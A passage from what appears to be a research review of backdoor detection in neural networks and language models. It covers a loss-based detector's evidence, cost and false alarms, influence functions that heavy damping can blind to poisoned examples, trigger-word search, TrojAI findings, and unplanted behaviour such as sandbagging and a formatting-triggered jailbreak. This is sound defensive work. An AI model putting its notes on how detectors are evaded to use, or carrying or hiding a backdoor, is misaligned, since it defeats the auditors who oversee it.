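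These nearly perfect scores come from a test that is easier than it looks. Every triggered reply was the same hostile sentence, so a text search of the replies would have perfectly separated the two groups. Because the method uses the loss on the model's reply, it may have responded partly to the unusual wording rather than to an unusual mechanism. The disguise was also designed to fool a detector that examines activations, so the perfect score on that model is weak evidence of how well the method would work against an attacker who targets the loss correlations.

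A smaller experiment addresses the first objection. Keenan and colleagues used a model that judges sums correctly when the prompt names Alice and by a false rule when it names Bob. The answer is "True" or "False" in both cases. With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, the version of the method that is given all inputs together separated Bob's examples perfectly. This is better evidence that the method detects how the model reaches an answer, although the two names still make the prompts visibly different.

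### Cost and false alarms

The method is slow because it runs the model on every input at every sampled setting of the weights. On one H100 GPU, an image took about 0.12 seconds with 2,000 samples, and around 250 samples would have been nearly as accurate. A text input took 12 seconds with Gemma 2B and 26 seconds with Llama 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for activation-based detectors on Gemma. At 12 seconds each, a million requests would take one GPU 139 days. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a faster detector first and using this method only on the inputs it flags.

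The trusted set of reference images can be small, but it has to be fairly clean. On one CIFAR-10 model, 50 reference images were enough for an AUC of 0.988. When 5% of the reference images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUC of the class-based version fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Reference images with a different trigger did not affect the AUC.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle. A detector can get a high defence score despite raising many of them. If it stopped an attack that otherwise always succeeded, it would still score 0.93 even if it rejected enough clean images to lower accuracy by 14 percentage points. Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold in practice by accepting a fixed rate of false alarms on trusted data, such as 5%. If 100 of a million requests contained a trigger, that threshold would produce about 50,000 false alarms, and at most one alarm in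 500 would be correct.

Unusual but harmless inputs could make this worse. The method also flags pictures altered to fool the classifier and pictures unlike the training data, though it detects the latter less well than the best specialized detectors do. When the method processes many inputs together, the different kinds of flagged input tend to form separate groups. In a language model with two backdoors, the triggered inputs formed one group for each backdoor. An auditor could examine a few inputs from each group instead of every flagged input.

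### Which examples planted the backdoor?

Once an auditor has found an input that triggers the backdoor, they can use the loss on the model's response as the observable for an influence function. If the training data are available, the poisoned examples should get high influence scores. But a model with a working backdoor fits those examples almost perfectly, so their gradients are tiny.

In a classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the training label's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that label. This size is 0.001 for a poisoned example with p = 0.999 and 0.5 for an ordinary example with p = 0.5. The ordinary example can get a higher influence score even if its gradient is only 1% aligned with the query's, because 0.5 × 0.01 is 0.005, five times what the poisoned example would get with full alignment.

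The inverse Hessian should partly correct this, because the curvature along the backdoor's direction is small too. If 1% of the data are poisoned, the average curvature there is about 0.00001. Dividing the squared gradient of a poisoned example, 0.000001, by this curvature gives 0.1. But adding a damping of 0.01 to the curvature reduces the result a thousandfold, to about 0.0001, so heavy damping can hide the poisoned examples from an auditor.

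Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, found that existing influence methods often did badly because they favoured training examples with large losses. They rescaled the gradients so that only their directions affected the influence scores. In tests on images, text and speech, the new scores identified up to 100% of the poisoned examples without flagging any clean ones. They also used the scores to identify the inputs under attack, since a model's response is suspicious if it depends unusually strongly on a few training examples. Their main method compared gradients without an inverse Hessian, so its success isn't evidence that curvature helps reveal backdoors.

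In later tests on language models by Li, Zhao and colleagues and by Rosser and Lee, curvature-based scores were worse than the best alternatives at finding harmful training examples. But those examples were openly harmful and involved no hidden trigger. Reading the data works less well when the poisoned examples look harmless, so influence scores may be more useful for finding backdoors than these results suggest.

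*SCOUT* (2025) looks for the trigger words instead. It trains a temporary classifier on part of the data, measures how strongly each word pushes predictions towards the class the attacker wants, and flags words with a consistently strong effect. It calls these measurements influence scores, but they describe how a word in the input affects the prediction, not how a training example affects the trained weights. A strong effect alone can't identify a trigger, since a word like "excellent" also pushes a film review towards the positive class.

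One could measure what curvature adds by planting a backdoor with innocent-looking examples, then ranking the training data by rescaled gradients with and without the inverse Hessian. Retraining without each ranking's top examples would show which one better identified the backdoor's cause.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers mostly study planted backdoors because they know in advance what an audit should find. Unwanted behaviour that develops in ordinary training may be harder to detect, since it needn't have a fixed trigger, a fixed response or a small group of training examples that caused it.

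Even planted backdoors can have wider effects. *ToxScreen* reports that some of its backdoored models scored very differently on tests of truthfulness, and that models became broadly easier to jailbreak. The backdoors evidently changed other behaviour in these models, contrary to what the flat-direction argument assumes.

Detection can also depend on how reliably a trigger works. In a TrojAI round on question answering, Reese and colleagues found that less reliable triggers lowered the AUC of the submitted detectors by a median of less than 0.05. In a later round on large language models, the best detectors from four teams had all scored a perfect 1.0, but on 12 models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few for a firm conclusion, but habits from ordinary training are probably closer to these less reliable triggers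 than to one that works 95% of the time.

Detection also depends on how researchers plant the backdoor. In the same round, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations detected triggered inputs with an average AUC of 0.998 when the unwanted text had always come directly after the trigger in training, but only 0.865 when it had come at a random later point. A method that scores well on one kind of planted backdoor may therefore score lower even on another planted kind.

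TrojAI also found "natural" trojans in clean models. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass, and somebody could exploit this shortcut much like a planted trigger. Detectors sometimes flagged clean models for this reason. That is encouraging for an auditor who wants to find any exploitable weakness, but the auditor can't conclude from an alarm that somebody tampered with the model.

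The method of Keenan and colleagues also requires the unwanted behaviour to be rare or absent among the trusted inputs. The habits that Rosser and Lee studied, such as telling users that their feelings are valid, appear in ordinary conversations. If the trusted set were made up of such conversations, it would contain these habits, and the method would treat them as normal.

There is also less reason to expect such habits in flat directions. An attacker has to preserve clean performance to avoid discovery, but ordinary training doesn't limit unwanted habits in this way, so they may share sharp directions with useful abilities. The method seems better suited to behaviour that appears only in unusual circumstances. Keenan and colleagues suggest it could detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, but they haven't tested this.

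Goodfire investigated a case in which formatting instructions made OLMo 2 7B comply with harmful requests. This case would make a good test because nobody planted the behaviour, yet it has a recognizable trigger. A researcher could build a trusted set from harmless requests with formatting instructions and harmful requests that the model still refuses. If the method flagged new answers that comply with harmful requests, but not harmless answers to equally unusual requests, that would be the first good evidence that it works on behaviour from ordinary training.
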